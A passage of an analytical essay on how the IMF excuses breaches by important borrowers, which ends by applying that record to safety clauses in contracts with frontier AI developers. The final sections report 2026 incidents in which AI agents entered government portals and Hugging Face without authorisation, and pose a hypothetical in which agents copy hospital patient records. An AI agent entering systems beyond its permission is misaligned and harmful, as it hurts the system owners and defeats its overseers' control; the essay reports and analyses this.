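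Pakistan's terms became much more generous after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States lifted its sanctions. In December, the IMF approved a three-year, low-interest loan of about $1.3 billion, and creditor governments rescheduled some $12.5 billion of Pakistan's debt on easy terms. Pakistan had already been working towards a cheaper IMF loan, and completing the previous programme had strengthened its case. The war in Afghanistan therefore probably explains the speed and scale of the help, especially the debt relief, better than it explains the IMF's willingness to lend at all.

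The halt in lending to Pakistan in 1998 is the clearer evidence, because neither the country's economy nor its debts had suddenly changed in the last week of May. Powerful shareholders can evidently have a borrower cut off for reasons unrelated to its programme, as well as protect one that has broken its terms.

A later episode fits this pattern. American troops left Afghanistan in 2021, and Pakistan became less useful to Washington. From late 2022, the IMF held up a review for months, insisting on higher taxes, higher energy prices and a market exchange rate, while Pakistan came close to default. The programme expired in June 2023 before all the money had been paid out, although a new $3 billion loan followed within weeks. Pakistan owed the IMF far more than it had in 2001, so a lender worried mainly about its own loans should have been more lenient.

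### Russia before and after the 1996 election

Stone based his model partly on this history, so the history cannot serve as a test of the model. It is still useful for comparing the three explanations because the political stakes changed on a known date.

In March 1996 the IMF approved a loan of about $10 billion to Russia over three years, to be paid monthly at first. Boris Yeltsin faced a presidential election in June against a Communist who was leading in many polls. The American and German governments badly wanted Yeltsin to win and publicly supported the loan. Russia promised to reduce its deficit and collect more tax. But Yeltsin made expensive promises to voters and tax revenue fell well short, and the IMF kept paying through the campaign.

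Yeltsin won the second round on 3 July. Later that month the IMF held back a payment because tax revenue was weak, then released it in August after the government took new measures. Russia's debts had hardly changed in those weeks and its tax problem was not new, so the election was the obvious difference. IMF staff might have been waiting for firmer figures, but that would not explain their patience in the spring.

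In July 1998, as investors sold roubles and Russian government bonds, the IMF led a rescue package of about $22 billion. It paid $4.8 billion at once, slightly less than planned because the Russian parliament had rejected some of the promised tax measures. Within weeks, the central bank had spent much of its foreign currency defending the rouble. On 17 August, Russia let the rouble fall, stopped paying its domestic bonds and suspended some payments by its companies and banks to foreign creditors. The IMF did not release the next payment, of about $4.3 billion, due in September.

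Russia was by then the IMF's largest debtor. German banks had lent it a great deal, and Washington still feared instability in a country with thousands of nuclear weapons. There were therefore both political and financial reasons to keep disbursing the loan. But the programme was mainly meant to prevent devaluation and default, and both had just happened.

The terms of the next loan again reflected the IMF's exposure to Russia. In July 1999 the IMF approved $4.5 billion, to be paid into an account at the IMF and used to repay what Russia already owed it. Even so, the IMF released only the first $640 million. It said Russia had fallen behind on reforms, though Western governments were also angry about the new war in Chechnya. By 2000 higher oil prices had made the loan much less necessary, so it is hard to say whether a more desperate Russia would have received the rest.

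### Senegal and the limits of one comparison

Senegal matters much less to the large shareholders than these three, although it is a long-standing partner of France. In June 2023 the IMF approved about $1.8 billion for it. The government that took office in 2024 announced that September that its predecessor had understated the country's deficits and debt. The state auditors later put government debt at the end of 2023 at nearly 100 percent of national income, compared with the official figure of about 74 percent. The IMF stopped paying, and a staff visit in autumn 2025 ended without agreement on a new programme.

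Argentina was paid after missing its reserves target by $10 billion, but it had not hidden the miss. Senegal's previous government had obtained money with false figures, a separate offence under IMF rules that can require a country to repay the money. The hidden debt also left the IMF unsure whether Senegal could repay its creditors, and the IMF may not lend to a country whose debt it considers unsustainable unless the country takes steps to make it sustainable again. An important borrower with the same hidden debt might also have had its lending halted.

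Russia is a closer match. In 1999 it emerged that the Russian central bank had used an offshore company to overstate its 1996 reserves. The IMF still approved a new loan that July, after Russia agreed to an audit and to publish the findings. On its own, this looks like favouritism towards a large debtor with nuclear weapons.

Pakistan is an exception to this contrast. In 2000, its military government revealed that earlier governments had understated the budget deficit to the IMF, much as Senegal's new leaders would later do. Pakistan was out of favour in Washington, yet it had a new loan before the end of the year. The hidden amounts were smaller than Senegal's and changed the assessment of the country's debt less, which may be why the IMF moved faster.

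Senegal's case shows that the IMF can stop paying a strategically unimportant borrower after a serious offence such as hiding debt. Showing that Senegal's unimportance caused the halt would require comparing it with an important borrower that had hidden a similar share of its debt.

### When important borrowers were cut off

The IMF had paid both Argentina and Russia after earlier breaches, so missed targets alone seldom explain why it later refused to pay them. Something else had usually changed.

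When the IMF cut off Russia in 1998 and Argentina in 2001, more lending had stopped helping. Each government was defending an exchange rate that investors no longer believed in, and each had received a large payment in the previous three months that failed to stop investors from pulling their money out. A shareholder that wanted to protect an ally, or its own banks, could no longer do so at a price it was willing to pay. The IMF refused after the political and financial damage of a collapse had become hard to avoid, so these refusals are weak evidence that it would have enforced its terms earlier.

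Loan payments to Argentina and Russia lost political value as soon as a vote made the president's prospects clear. Macri had no realistic hope of re-election after his defeat in the 2019 primary, and Yeltsin was safe in office after his victory in 1996.

In 1998, the shareholders cared more about Pakistan's nuclear tests than about its stability. They changed their minds within months, once they saw that the punishment might bring down the economy of a country with nuclear weapons.

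Repayment dates may also have made refusal easier. Argentina owed the IMF $44 billion at the end of 2019 but did not have to repay any principal for nearly two years. In September 2003, when it owed much less but had just missed a payment, it reached an agreement within a day.

Most of these refusals were also fairly short. Pakistan waited less than eight months for new IMF money after its nuclear tests, Russia eleven months after its default, and Argentina thirteen months after December 2001. The long gap after 2019 was partly Argentina's choice, since Fernández did not want the rest of Macri's loan. An important borrower could lose IMF funding for long enough to suffer a severe crisis, but it had good reason to expect lending to resume.

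## Rules meant to stop lenders making exceptions

The IMF dealt with Argentina, Pakistan and Russia case by case. In Stone's theory, both the IMF and its important borrowers could gain if the IMF committed to strict enforcement in advance. In 2002 the IMF tried to bind itself in roughly this way with a rule for its largest loans, but in 2010 its board rewrote the rule so that Greece could borrow.

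### The exceptional access policy

The IMF normally lends a member no more than a fixed multiple of its quota. From 1994 to 2008 the limit was 100 percent of quota a year and 300 percent in total. A 1983 clause let the board exceed these limits in "exceptional circumstances", which the board did not define. Between 1995 and 2002 it approved 11 programmes above the limits for countries that investors were fleeing, starting with Mexico.

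*The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy* (Arora, De Las Casas and colleagues, 2024), an evaluation for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office, explains why so much discretion came to seem untenable. It left the IMF open to political pressure to lend even when a programme would probably fail. Private lenders might also take more risks if they expected the IMF to rescue their borrowers, and members could not be sure of equal treatment.

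In September 2002 the IMF therefore adopted four criteria for very large loans to countries facing an investor panic.

1. The country needs more money than the normal limits allow.
2. There is a high probability that its debt will remain sustainable.
3. It has good prospects of borrowing from private investors again before it has to finish repaying the IMF.
4. Its programme has a reasonably strong prospect of success, given the government's political and administrative capacity.

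Staff also had to consult the board earlier than usual and evaluate each programme after it ended. The IMF rejected a fixed ceiling on large loans because a ceiling might stop it from responding to a crisis. All four criteria left room for judgement.

The policy mainly addressed the decision to approve a loan. It did little about waivers, and until 2016 it was unclear whether staff had to reapply the criteria at each review.

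The old clause also remained in force, and it let the board lend to countries that failed the criteria. The board used it in September 2003 for Argentina, which failed the criteria on debt and market access. In 2009 the IMF extended the policy to all very large loans from its general resources, and the clause lapsed. After that, the board had to change a criterion before it could lend on this scale to a country that failed it.

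### How the board changed the rule for Greece

The problem arose within about a year.

1. In April 2010, Greece asked for help after losing access to private credit. The IMF's share of the rescue was to be €30 billion, or 3,212 percent of Greece's quota. The normal limit was by then 600 percent.
2. IMF staff could not say that Greece's debt was sustainable with high probability, even if the government carried out the whole programme, according to Schadler (2016), in *Living with Rules*.
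3. Greece could have met the criterion by planning to restructure its debt, which would have meant losses or delays for its creditors. The IMF went ahead without seeking a restructuring.
4. Staff wrote an exemption into their report on the loan request, IMF's *Greece* (2010), dated 5 May. It allowed a very large loan despite doubts about the debt if there was "a high risk of international systemic spillovers".
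5. The board approved the loan that month, and by doing so changed the policy for every member.

A policy change would normally have had its own paper. Including this one in the Greek report gave many directors little chance to consider it, a complaint that Arora and colleagues attribute to De Las Casas's *The IMF Executive Board and the Euro Area Crisis* (2016).

The defence was that refusing Greece would have hurt other countries, because the euro area had no emergency fund that could lend to other governments if investors abandoned them too. This argument deserves weight, because the IMF is responsible to all its members and a chain of defaults would have harmed people who had no part in Greece's borrowing. The exemption was also open to other countries. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *Two Key IMF Decisions* records that the board used it again for Ireland and Portugal, and the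 board also used it for a second Greek loan in 2012.

But only a country whose collapse would damage others could qualify for the exemption, so a borrower's importance became a formal reason for leniency. Two months after Portugal, St Kitts and Nevis also received a very large loan relative to its quota, but its programme included a debt restructuring. This tiny Caribbean state could not plausibly have argued that its default would endanger the world's financial system. The contrast does not prove unequal treatment, though, because St Kitts's debt may have been in worse shape than Portugal's.

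The defence also grew weaker with time. Europe built firewalls, and the IMF's later evaluations of the euro area loans questioned whether borrowers still met the debt criterion at reviews held after the firewalls were in place. The IMF's *Greece* (2013) found that the government had cut its deficit substantially, but that confidence and growth had not returned. It also criticised the delay in restructuring Greece's debt, which did not happen until 2012.

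The episode fits Stone's argument that the IMF cannot commit itself while its decisions reflect what the board wants at the time. It is weaker evidence of why the board wanted to lend, since Greece's partners had political reasons to keep it in the euro as well as banks that held its bonds. The policy was still of some use because it made the IMF put its reason for the exception in writing, which an undefined clause would not have required. Six years later, the IMF rejected that reason.

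### What replaced the exemption

In 2016 the board removed the exemption. It had concluded that lending on these terms was an unreliable way to stop a crisis from spreading and could delay fixing a country's debt problems. Such lending could also leave private creditors with lower priority for repayment, because borrowers usually repay the IMF first.

| Year | When the IMF could make a very large loan to a country with doubtful debts |
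|---|---|
| 2002 | Only by using the old exceptions clause |
| 2009 | Only if planned policies or a restructuring would make the debt sustainable with high probability |
| 2010 | Also if there was a high risk of damage to the international financial system |
| 2016 | Only if money from other sources would improve the debt outlook and better protect the IMF |

The 2016 version created what the IMF calls a grey zone, for countries whose debt is probably sustainable but not with high probability. One way for a country in this zone to qualify is to get its creditors to wait longer for repayment without reducing what it owes. No country had used that option by 2023.

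Expected borrowing from private investors also counts as money from other sources. The IMF has no standard method for predicting when investors will return, and its staff have often relied on a country's recent borrowing as evidence. An optimistic forecast can therefore help a country pass both the debt test and the market access test. The IMF made very large loans to Argentina in 2018 and Egypt in 2020 while their debts were in the grey zone.

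A government can also avoid the criteria if the IMF raises the normal limit. Arora and colleagues report that higher limits in 2022 and 2023 allowed some programmes to stay below the threshold.

### What the evaluators concluded

Arora and colleagues examined 38 very large programmes approved after the policy's adoption and finished by July 2023. These made up about a third of programmes financed from the IMF's general resources, but over 80 percent of the money. The evaluators thought the policy was better than the unlimited discretion it replaced, because it made staff and directors consider the main risks in a structured way. But it had not produced the higher standards the IMF intended. Only the debt criterion was stricter than the rules for ordinary loans, and successive changes had made it easier to meet.

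Very large programmes had much the same results as ordinary loans. Governments completed 45 percent of the very large programmes and 42 percent of the others, and about a third of each group succeeded by the IMF's own definition. The forecasts for very large programmes were more optimistic. According to the IMF's *The Chair's Summing Up* (2024), some directors viewed the results more favourably because these borrowers had started in deeper trouble and still did as well as the rest. Both that view and a less favourable one are possible. The policy's greatest success would be preventing bad loans, but the IMF's regional departments keep no systematic record of countries that showed interest in a very large loan and did not get one.

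The evaluators confirmed that staff and management came under strong pressure in high-stakes cases. Most staff thought the criteria had not been enough to protect the IMF from this pressure. Some staff had objected strongly to the Greek loan of 2010 and the Argentine loan of 2018, and management overruled them. But the evaluators found no direct evidence that staff had worked backwards from a decision to lend. They also named cases in which the criteria restrained the IMF. It interrupted programmes in Greece in 2013, Ukraine in 2014 and Argentina in 2019 when staff judged that the country no longer met all the criteria.

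Hagan (2025), a former General Counsel of the IMF, was blunter. He gave his essay *The IMF's Exceptional Access Policy* the subtitle "It's Not Working".

The evaluators suggested considering a new exceptions clause. If the board wanted to lend for strategic reasons to a country that failed a criterion, it would have to say so and vote on it openly, instead of interpreting the criterion loosely. The board could still make exceptions, but the clause is meant to make each one embarrassing enough to keep them rare. The danger is that only countries with powerful allies would get one. Between 2003 and 2009, the board used an earlier exceptions clause for seven of 19 very large programmes, although three of those seven were for kinds of crisis that the policy did not yet cover. In December 2024, most directors were willing to consider a new clause, but many had reservations.

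The IMF's management decided to pursue some of the evaluators' recommendations through a wider review of how the IMF designs programmes and sets conditions, according to the IMF's *Implementation Plan in Response to the Board-Endorsed Recommendations*. The review centres on 132 programmes, after which the board is to reaffirm or revise the 2002 guidelines on conditionality, according to an IMF presentation (2026). As of July 2026, the review was still due later that year, according to the Bretton Woods Project's *New Independent Evaluation Office report calls for stronger integration of climate* (2026).

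The main themes the IMF (2026) listed for public consultation include realistic adjustment, planning for uncertainty and countries that borrow repeatedly. They do not include unequal treatment, though Boston University's *Toward More Effective IMF Programs*, a brief written for the review, raised it.

In the meantime, staff work from the IMF's *Operational Guidance Note on Program Design and Conditionality* (2024), which calls for more realistic forecasts and more systematic contingency plans. Both could reduce the need for exceptions. If Arden's programme had set in advance a lower reserves target that would apply if copper prices fell, the board would have had no breach to forgive. Staff prepared contingency plans for only some of the very large programmes that Arora and colleagues studied, and usually did not share them outside the IMF.

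### Demanding reforms before payment

If a lender pays only for reforms the borrower has already made, as the World Bank now mostly does, it does not have to decide whether to punish or excuse broken promises, or when to end a suspension.

Lenders are still tempted to be lenient, however, because refusing to approve a loan can hurt a valued borrower as much as suspending one. They can still be lenient when they approve a loan and set its terms, and the evidence suggests that they are. Clark and Dolan found that countries closer to the United States faced somewhat fewer prior actions, and Dreher and colleagues found that members of the UN Security Council faced fewer at the IMF.

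*The Evolution of World Bank Conditionality*, by Cormier and Manger, gives some evidence that the favours are limited. They used a computer to sort over 20,000 World Bank conditions from 1989 to 2015 by topic. The year of a loan explained up to half of the variation in a topic's prominence, while almost nothing about the borrower mattered much except whether it was poor. The borrower should have mattered more if the Bank chose topics to please its shareholders' friends. But the Bank could still have favoured some borrowers with easier conditions, since two conditions on the same topic can differ greatly in difficulty.

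Prior actions also give the lender no leverage after it pays. A government can raise electricity prices in March, receive the money in April and reverse the increase in June. They therefore work best for reforms that are hard to undo, such as selling a state company. They cannot replace a target for reserves a year ahead, because a country that already had the reserves would not need the loan.

### Smaller and more frequent payments

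If a lender pays in small instalments, withholding one does less harm, so the lender should find it easier to refuse. In the invented example used earlier to explain Stone's model, the IMF's reputation was worth 10 units, but it would have lost 12 by withholding a half-yearly payment from an indispensable borrower, so it always paid. If it paid every three months instead, it would lose only 6 by withholding one payment, and it could credibly threaten to do so.

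But withholding a smaller payment also hurts the borrower less. The indispensable borrower would lose 2 units instead of 4, so it would still break its terms eight times in ten. Quarterly payments would change nothing for the merely important borrower, because the IMF would withhold two of them instead of one larger payment. However finely the IMF divides the loan, it will never withhold an amount that makes it lose more than 10 units itself. At that limit, the important borrower would lose 5 units and break its terms five times in ten, compared with two in ten for an ordinary borrower.

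Even this assumes that withholding a smaller payment does less harm. Investors may panic if the IMF withholds any payment, however small.

The IMF paid out Russia's 1996 loan monthly, which allowed a suspension as short as a few weeks that summer. But the monthly schedule had not stopped the IMF from paying throughout Yeltsin's election campaign.

For its largest loans, the IMF tends to pay out much of the money early instead. Arora and colleagues sorted the very large programmes into four groups by type of crisis, and the first two payments averaged between 37 and 54 percent of the loan in each group. The usual reason for paying early is that a large first payment can calm investors. The evaluators found little sign that it brought private money back, and warned that it is especially risky when the reforms come late.

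Small instalments make it easier to act on a breach, but the lender can still be lenient at all four points. It can still grant waivers, lower the next target, or set a generous payment schedule when it writes the terms. More reviews also give even a diligent government more chances to miss a condition, which may make waivers look routine.

### Giving the decision to an independent body

Stone proposes making the IMF independent of the governments that own it. If the officials making its decisions cared no more about an important borrower than about an ordinary one, their loss from a full suspension in the invented example would be 6 units instead of 16. They would then carry out the suspension, and the important borrower would break its terms only two times in ten.

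Stone found favouritism mainly in how long suspensions lasted, so the decision to resume payment is the most important one to delegate. The same officials would also have to judge waivers and revised targets, because otherwise a shareholder could protect a borrower by preventing a suspension.

The designers of the exceptional access policy also worried about private dealings between management and the largest shareholders, but they chose instead to involve the whole board earlier. Stone's theory suggests that this is the wrong response, because the board represents the governments that interfere. Involving the whole board still has some merit, because it includes countries that resent special treatment for others. In practice, directors often had little time to object. In nearly half of the very large programmes, they received the papers for the first informal meeting a day or less in advance.

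Independence would be hard to secure. If the board delegated the decision by an ordinary vote, it could take that power back in the next crisis, much as it changed the debt criterion in 2010. An amendment to the IMF's founding articles would be harder to reverse, but the United States, whose influence Stone most wants to limit, could block it.

An independent body might still be lenient, either to protect the IMF's old loans or because its officials trusted a particular government. Shareholder governments could also try to influence its appointments. If they failed, they could lend to friendly governments directly, as the US Treasury did with Argentina in 2025, but then they would at least bear the cost themselves.

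Stone's evidence for the problem is stronger than his evidence that this remedy would work, because he did not compare the IMF with a similar lender whose owners could not intervene. Central banks are an imperfect guide, since an interest rate applies to a whole economy, whereas the IMF would have to refuse individual governments.

### Making borrowers compete for the same money

Jakob Svensson, who had studied the World Bank's adjustment loans with Dollar, proposed another solution in a 2003 article, *Why Conditional Aid Does Not Work and What Can Be Done About It?* An aid agency would promise a single sum to a group of countries and divide it later according to how well each had done. Agencies usually set aside money for each country in advance, so if one country fails to reform, the agency official responsible for its aid gains nothing by withholding the money and may have to explain why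 the budget went unspent.

Suppose a donor has $600 million for three countries. Under the usual system, each expects $200 million, and if one does not reform, its share goes unspent. With a common pot, the donor can immediately split that share between the other two, raising each to $300 million. Those two governments now benefit when the donor withholds the money, and they will complain loudly if it pays the third anyway.

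In the notation used earlier for Stone's model, the lender would carry out a suspension if

*w* × *C* ≤ *R* + *B*,

where *B* is the value to the lender of giving the money to someone else. A full suspension of the important borrower costs 16 units and the lender's reputation is worth 10, so the threat becomes credible once *B* reaches 6. Unlike the value of a reputation, this gain does not depend on what borrowers will believe in future.

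Competition also helps the lender tell bad luck from bad policy. If Arden and two neighbours all export copper and all miss their reserves targets by about a tenth when the price falls, the lower price is probably the cause. If Arden misses by a third while its neighbours miss by a tenth, its government's policies are more likely to be responsible for the difference. The lender can then excuse only the shared part of the shortfall.

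The closest existing example is the formula that the World Bank's arm for the poorest countries uses to divide its budget. When one country's policy score falls, more money becomes available to the others. Geginat and Kraay found that politically motivated aid explained little of this lending, as Svensson would hope. Their finding is only suggestive, because they did not test whether the formula was the reason.

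A common pot would make it harder to excuse a breach or resume payment early, because other borrowers would lose out. World Bank staff could still be lenient in the scores they award. A donor could also keep some money outside the pot for countries it wanted to help regardless of their conduct.

The proposal suits the IMF much less well. The IMF lends to countries in trouble, and in Stone's account its shareholders can enlarge its resources when needed. Money it withholds from one country therefore does not usually go to another. In a quiet year there may be no other large borrower to compete, and in a general crisis the IMF would find it hard to refuse a desperate country because its neighbour had reformed faster. A shareholder that wants to save a particular ally may also put little value on what the money could do elsewhere. *B* is then close to zero for that shareholder, and competition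 would put the least pressure on the borrower it favours.

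## What the lending record implies for contracts with frontier AI developers

The IMF has staff who write loan conditions, reviews every few months to check them, and many other borrowers watching how it treats each one. It has still excused countries whose troubles would have hurt it or its most powerful members. When a frontier AI developer, a company that builds the most capable AI systems, signs a contract with safety terms, the investor, creditor, customer or government on the other side would have to enforce them, usually without a system like the IMF's. If that party also depends on the developer, it may excuse a breach for much the same reasons.

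Stone, Breen, Dreher and their colleagues wrote about governments that borrow money, so applying their results to contracts with AI developers is an inference. Whether the results apply depends on what the developer's counterparty would lose by enforcing the contract, and on which of the lenders' motives it shares.

### What each counterparty would lose

OpenAI and Anthropic have signed for most of the computing power that AI firms have on order. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) lists $730.4 billion in contracts for OpenAI and $671.5 billion for Anthropic. The next largest buyer, Microsoft, has $70.9 billion. The tally is the site's own and counts some contracts at their maximum value, so the totals are probably too high, but orders are still highly concentrated. OpenAI accounts for all of the roughly $300 billion listed for Oracle as a supplier.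 If Oracle fell out with OpenAI, it would struggle to find another buyer for an order of that size.

The IMF keeps its money when it suspends a loan, but a cloud company that cuts off a developer's computing power loses sales. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean 2026), Anthropic has promised to spend at least $276.2 billion with Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. Amazon's share is $110 billion over about ten years, an average of $2.75 billion a quarter. Payments will be uneven because Anthropic pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, but a three-month suspension by Amazon could put roughly that much at risk.

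The supplier might lose much more. AIStockWire reports that Anthropic can end each of the three contracts if the supplier commits a material breach and does not fix it. If a supplier cut off service after a safety incident without a clear contractual right to do so, it could therefore release Anthropic from the rest of its minimum spending.

Cutting off a developer would also hurt suppliers' shareholders. On 8 October 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, well below the $70 billion figure that had been circulating. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell 8 percent that day, and Oracle's fell 6 percent. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) claims only that the falls followed the report, not that the report caused them. Shares in exposed banks also fell when the IMF suspended lending to Russia in 1998, and news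 that a major supplier had cut off OpenAI would probably hurt suppliers' shares more than a disappointing revenue figure would.

Suppliers are also like creditors, because they build data centres years before the developer pays for them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals would cost it about $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* reports revenue of $16.8 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion at an annual rate. The suppliers can collect in full only if Anthropic keeps growing or raises more money. A safety suspension that slowed its growth would endanger their payments, much as cutting off a heavily indebted country endangers repayment of a lender's earlier loans.

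Amazon is Anthropic's supplier, investor and creditor. It has put $13 billion into Anthropic since 2023, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*, or about $18 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*. It also holds $6.2 billion in notes that can convert into shares, so even as a creditor it gains from a high valuation. Its shares carry no votes and it has no seat on Anthropic's board, so it has little say over safety inside the company.

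Amazon does have leverage through the money it has not yet paid. It has agreed to provide up to $15 billion in tranches of $5 billion, an arrangement that resembles an IMF loan. The conditions Mint describes are targets for computing capacity, but the tranches could also depend on a safety condition. If the company missed it, Amazon would have to decide whether to withhold $5 billion from a business in which it owns roughly 9 percent.

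Customers have less at stake. A business that uses Claude would have to do without the work it had handed over until it could move to another model, which may be easy to find. Anthropic made 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which bill the customer and keep a fee. All three also compete with Anthropic. A cloud company that stopped selling Claude would lose the fees, but it might win some of those customers for its own models.

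The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, ordered its staff in March 2026 to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The date comes from the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The deadline is a rough guide to how long a very large user thinks it needs to stop relying on one developer. A government may also fear falling behind a rival state. When asked about slowing AI down, President Trump said that the people who wanted this were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot", as quoted in Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). A government with this view would think that giving up a developer's software also meant losing ground to a rival, which it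 would consider a far greater loss.

### One safety clause at the four points of leniency

Merrow, a hypothetical AI developer, is to receive $15 billion from a cloud company in three payments of $5 billion. The cloud company already owns $60 billion of Merrow shares. Under the draft contract, Merrow's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) must not enter outside computer systems without permission, and Merrow must report any such entry within three days. An outside evaluator checks compliance before the second and third payments.

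1. Approving the deal. The cloud company's own engineers doubt that Merrow can control its agents. The company signs anyway, because a competitor is ready to take its place.

2. Setting the terms. Merrow's lawyers narrow the clause so that it covers only entries that expose personal data. A researcher who counted safety clauses would see no change.

3. Judging a breach. In month eight, Merrow's agents enter a hospital's billing system and copy patients' records. Merrow takes 20 days to report it. The cloud company accepts new safeguards as corrective action, waives both breaches and pays the second $5 billion. It also extends the reporting deadline to 30 days, so the same delay would not be a breach next time.

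4. Resuming payment. In month fourteen it happens again, and the cloud company withholds the last tranche. The contract requires the evaluator to repeat all its tests before payment resumes, which would take four months. After five weeks the cloud company accepts a letter from Merrow's chief executive instead.

The narrowing at the second point matters more than it may seem. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents took several actions on US government websites that nobody had requested, including posting Securities and Exchange Commission data elsewhere on the internet. OpenAI said none of this was a breach, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's systems carried out unexpected activity on US govt websites*. Merrow's narrowed clause would not have applied either, because the data were public.

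The cloud company could behave like this without being cynical. Suppose it expects a four-month suspension to cut the value of its shares in Merrow by a tenth, or $6 billion, and to cost it $2 billion in computing sales. Suppose also that the suspension would lower the chance of another serious incident from 30 percent to 10 percent, and that such an incident would cost the cloud company $5 billion and outsiders, such as hospitals and patients, $50 billion.

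| | Cost of the full suspension | Expected benefit of the full suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud company | $8 billion | 0.2 × $5 billion = $1 billion |
| Outsiders | none | 0.2 × $50 billion = $10 billion |
| Together | $8 billion | $11 billion |

The suspension's total benefit exceeds its total cost, but the cloud company would pay $8 billion for a benefit of $1 billion. If courts made Merrow compensate the people it harmed, part of the $50 billion would fall on Merrow's shareholders, and the cloud company would have more reason to enforce, though it would still bear only part of the harm.

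A stricter clause can lead to weaker enforcement. Suppose Merrow's agents carry out 10 million tasks a month and make an unauthorised entry in one task per million. A clause that forbade every such entry, however trivial, would be breached about ten times a month. The cloud company would soon be granting waivers routinely, as the IMF seems to do when it attaches too many conditions to a programme. If the clause applied only above a stated level of harm, the company would have fewer breaches to judge and less excuse for ignoring them.

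### How closely a developer resembles a valued borrower

Much of the money already spent on developers, like the money in an old loan, is hard to recover. Amazon built a data centre campus, Rainier, and dedicates it to training and running Anthropic's models. If Anthropic collapsed, Amazon could rent the buildings and chips to someone else, but perhaps not quickly or at the same price.

In Stone's model, the IMF's threats depend on its reputation with other borrowers. A supplier that gets almost all its contracts from one developer has very few other customers with whom to build such a reputation, so its position may be weaker than the IMF's in this respect.

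The comparison is weaker on motive. The IMF answers to governments, and the best evidence of favouritism concerns those governments' interest in winning votes on the UN Security Council or keeping countries tied to France stable. An investor has no foreign policy, so if it excuses a developer, it will do so to protect its money. The evidence that lenders do this is weaker, since Breen had bank data for only part of his sample and Geginat and Kraay found little sign of it at the World Bank.

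The lending record is more informative about governments that depend on developers than about investors or suppliers. A company may well be more sensitive to losses than the IMF, whose member countries can increase its resources and whose borrowers usually repay it before other creditors. This is a reasonable guess based on how companies work, but the lending studies did not test it.

Unlike a state, a developer can also be wound up in bankruptcy or sold. If it failed, its creditors could sell its chips and models to a new owner, so the public might not lose the technology. This should make a government less afraid of enforcing its conditions, though it would do little for investors whose shares had become worthless.

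Private contracts also allow milder penalties. The IMF can do little about a broken promise except withhold further payments. A cloud company and a developer could agree on a fixed charge for each breach, and the company could go to court if the developer refused to pay. A $200 million charge would hurt Merrow, but it wouldn't halt its work and would frighten its investors much less than a suspension would. Stone's model doesn't include such a penalty, which a cloud company that depends on the developer would find much easier to impose than a suspension.

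Customers can also switch to a rival developer. Business Today's *‘If it’s not under human control, it’s not worth pursuing’* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has argued that organisations should be able to improve their AI systems without depending on a single model provider. A customer that can switch in a week has little reason to put up with a serious breach. But switching improves safety only if the rival is safer, and Hindustan Times mentions incidents involving agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

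A country in a currency crisis can usually borrow only from the IMF, but an AI developer can have several suppliers. Anthropic, for example, runs its models on chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. If one supplier enforced a safety clause, Anthropic might move its work to another, and the first supplier would lose business without making anyone safer. Anthropic could not do this quickly at present, since it says that demand for Claude exceeds the computing power it can get. Suppliers would have the most influence if they all adopted the same clause, but that would raise problems under competition law.

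The cloud companies might even enforce a clause too eagerly. Anthropic's filing describes them as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", and warns that they could favour their own models. One of them could use a minor safety breach as a pretext for dropping Claude. The IMF never gains from a borrower's failure in this way, so the lending record can't show how often this would happen.

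The difference that most favours leniency, shown in the table above, is whom the terms protect. The IMF partly protects its own money when it enforces its conditions, whereas a clause against entering outside systems mainly protects the owners of those systems, such as hospitals. Lenders have excused breaches even when their own money was at stake, and a counterparty enforcing a clause that mainly protects others has less reason to be firm.

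### What counterparties did after the incidents of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent accessed files without authorisation on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. In July more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents took part in an incident that ended with a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during security tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

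These incidents gave counterparties a reason to suspend payments or services, end a contract, or claim compensation. None of the reports cited here describes an investor, customer or supplier that did any of these.

Hugging Face took a soft line at first. In July its chief executive, Clément Delangue, was not suing OpenAI but wanted $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the agents had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. Payment in computing power might have tied Hugging Face more closely to the company that had harmed it.

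*OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that a public interest law group sued OpenAI in late September, arguing that the company was responsible for what its agents did. The group wants a court to stop the agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the case meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). An advocacy group has no shares or computing contracts to lose, so it risks less by being strict with OpenAI than the company's business partners do.

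Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and one of its largest suppliers, had a great deal to lose. Nadella responded to the year's incidents by proposing that companies treat powerful models as possible "insider risks" and that an authorised person always be able to stop a model in the middle of a task. He also called for independent audits and the disclosure of incidents, according to Financial Express' *'Insider risks': Microsoft CEO demands kill switch mechanism for advanced AI models*. These precautions are sensible for anyone using AI and would make Microsoft's customers less dependent on any one developer, but they did not penalise OpenAI.

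Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced an investigation and said the country had expressed its "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The government later accepted every recommendation of a rapid review. It plans a law in 2027 that would require developers to report such incidents immediately and would create a regulator that could impose sanctions, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*.

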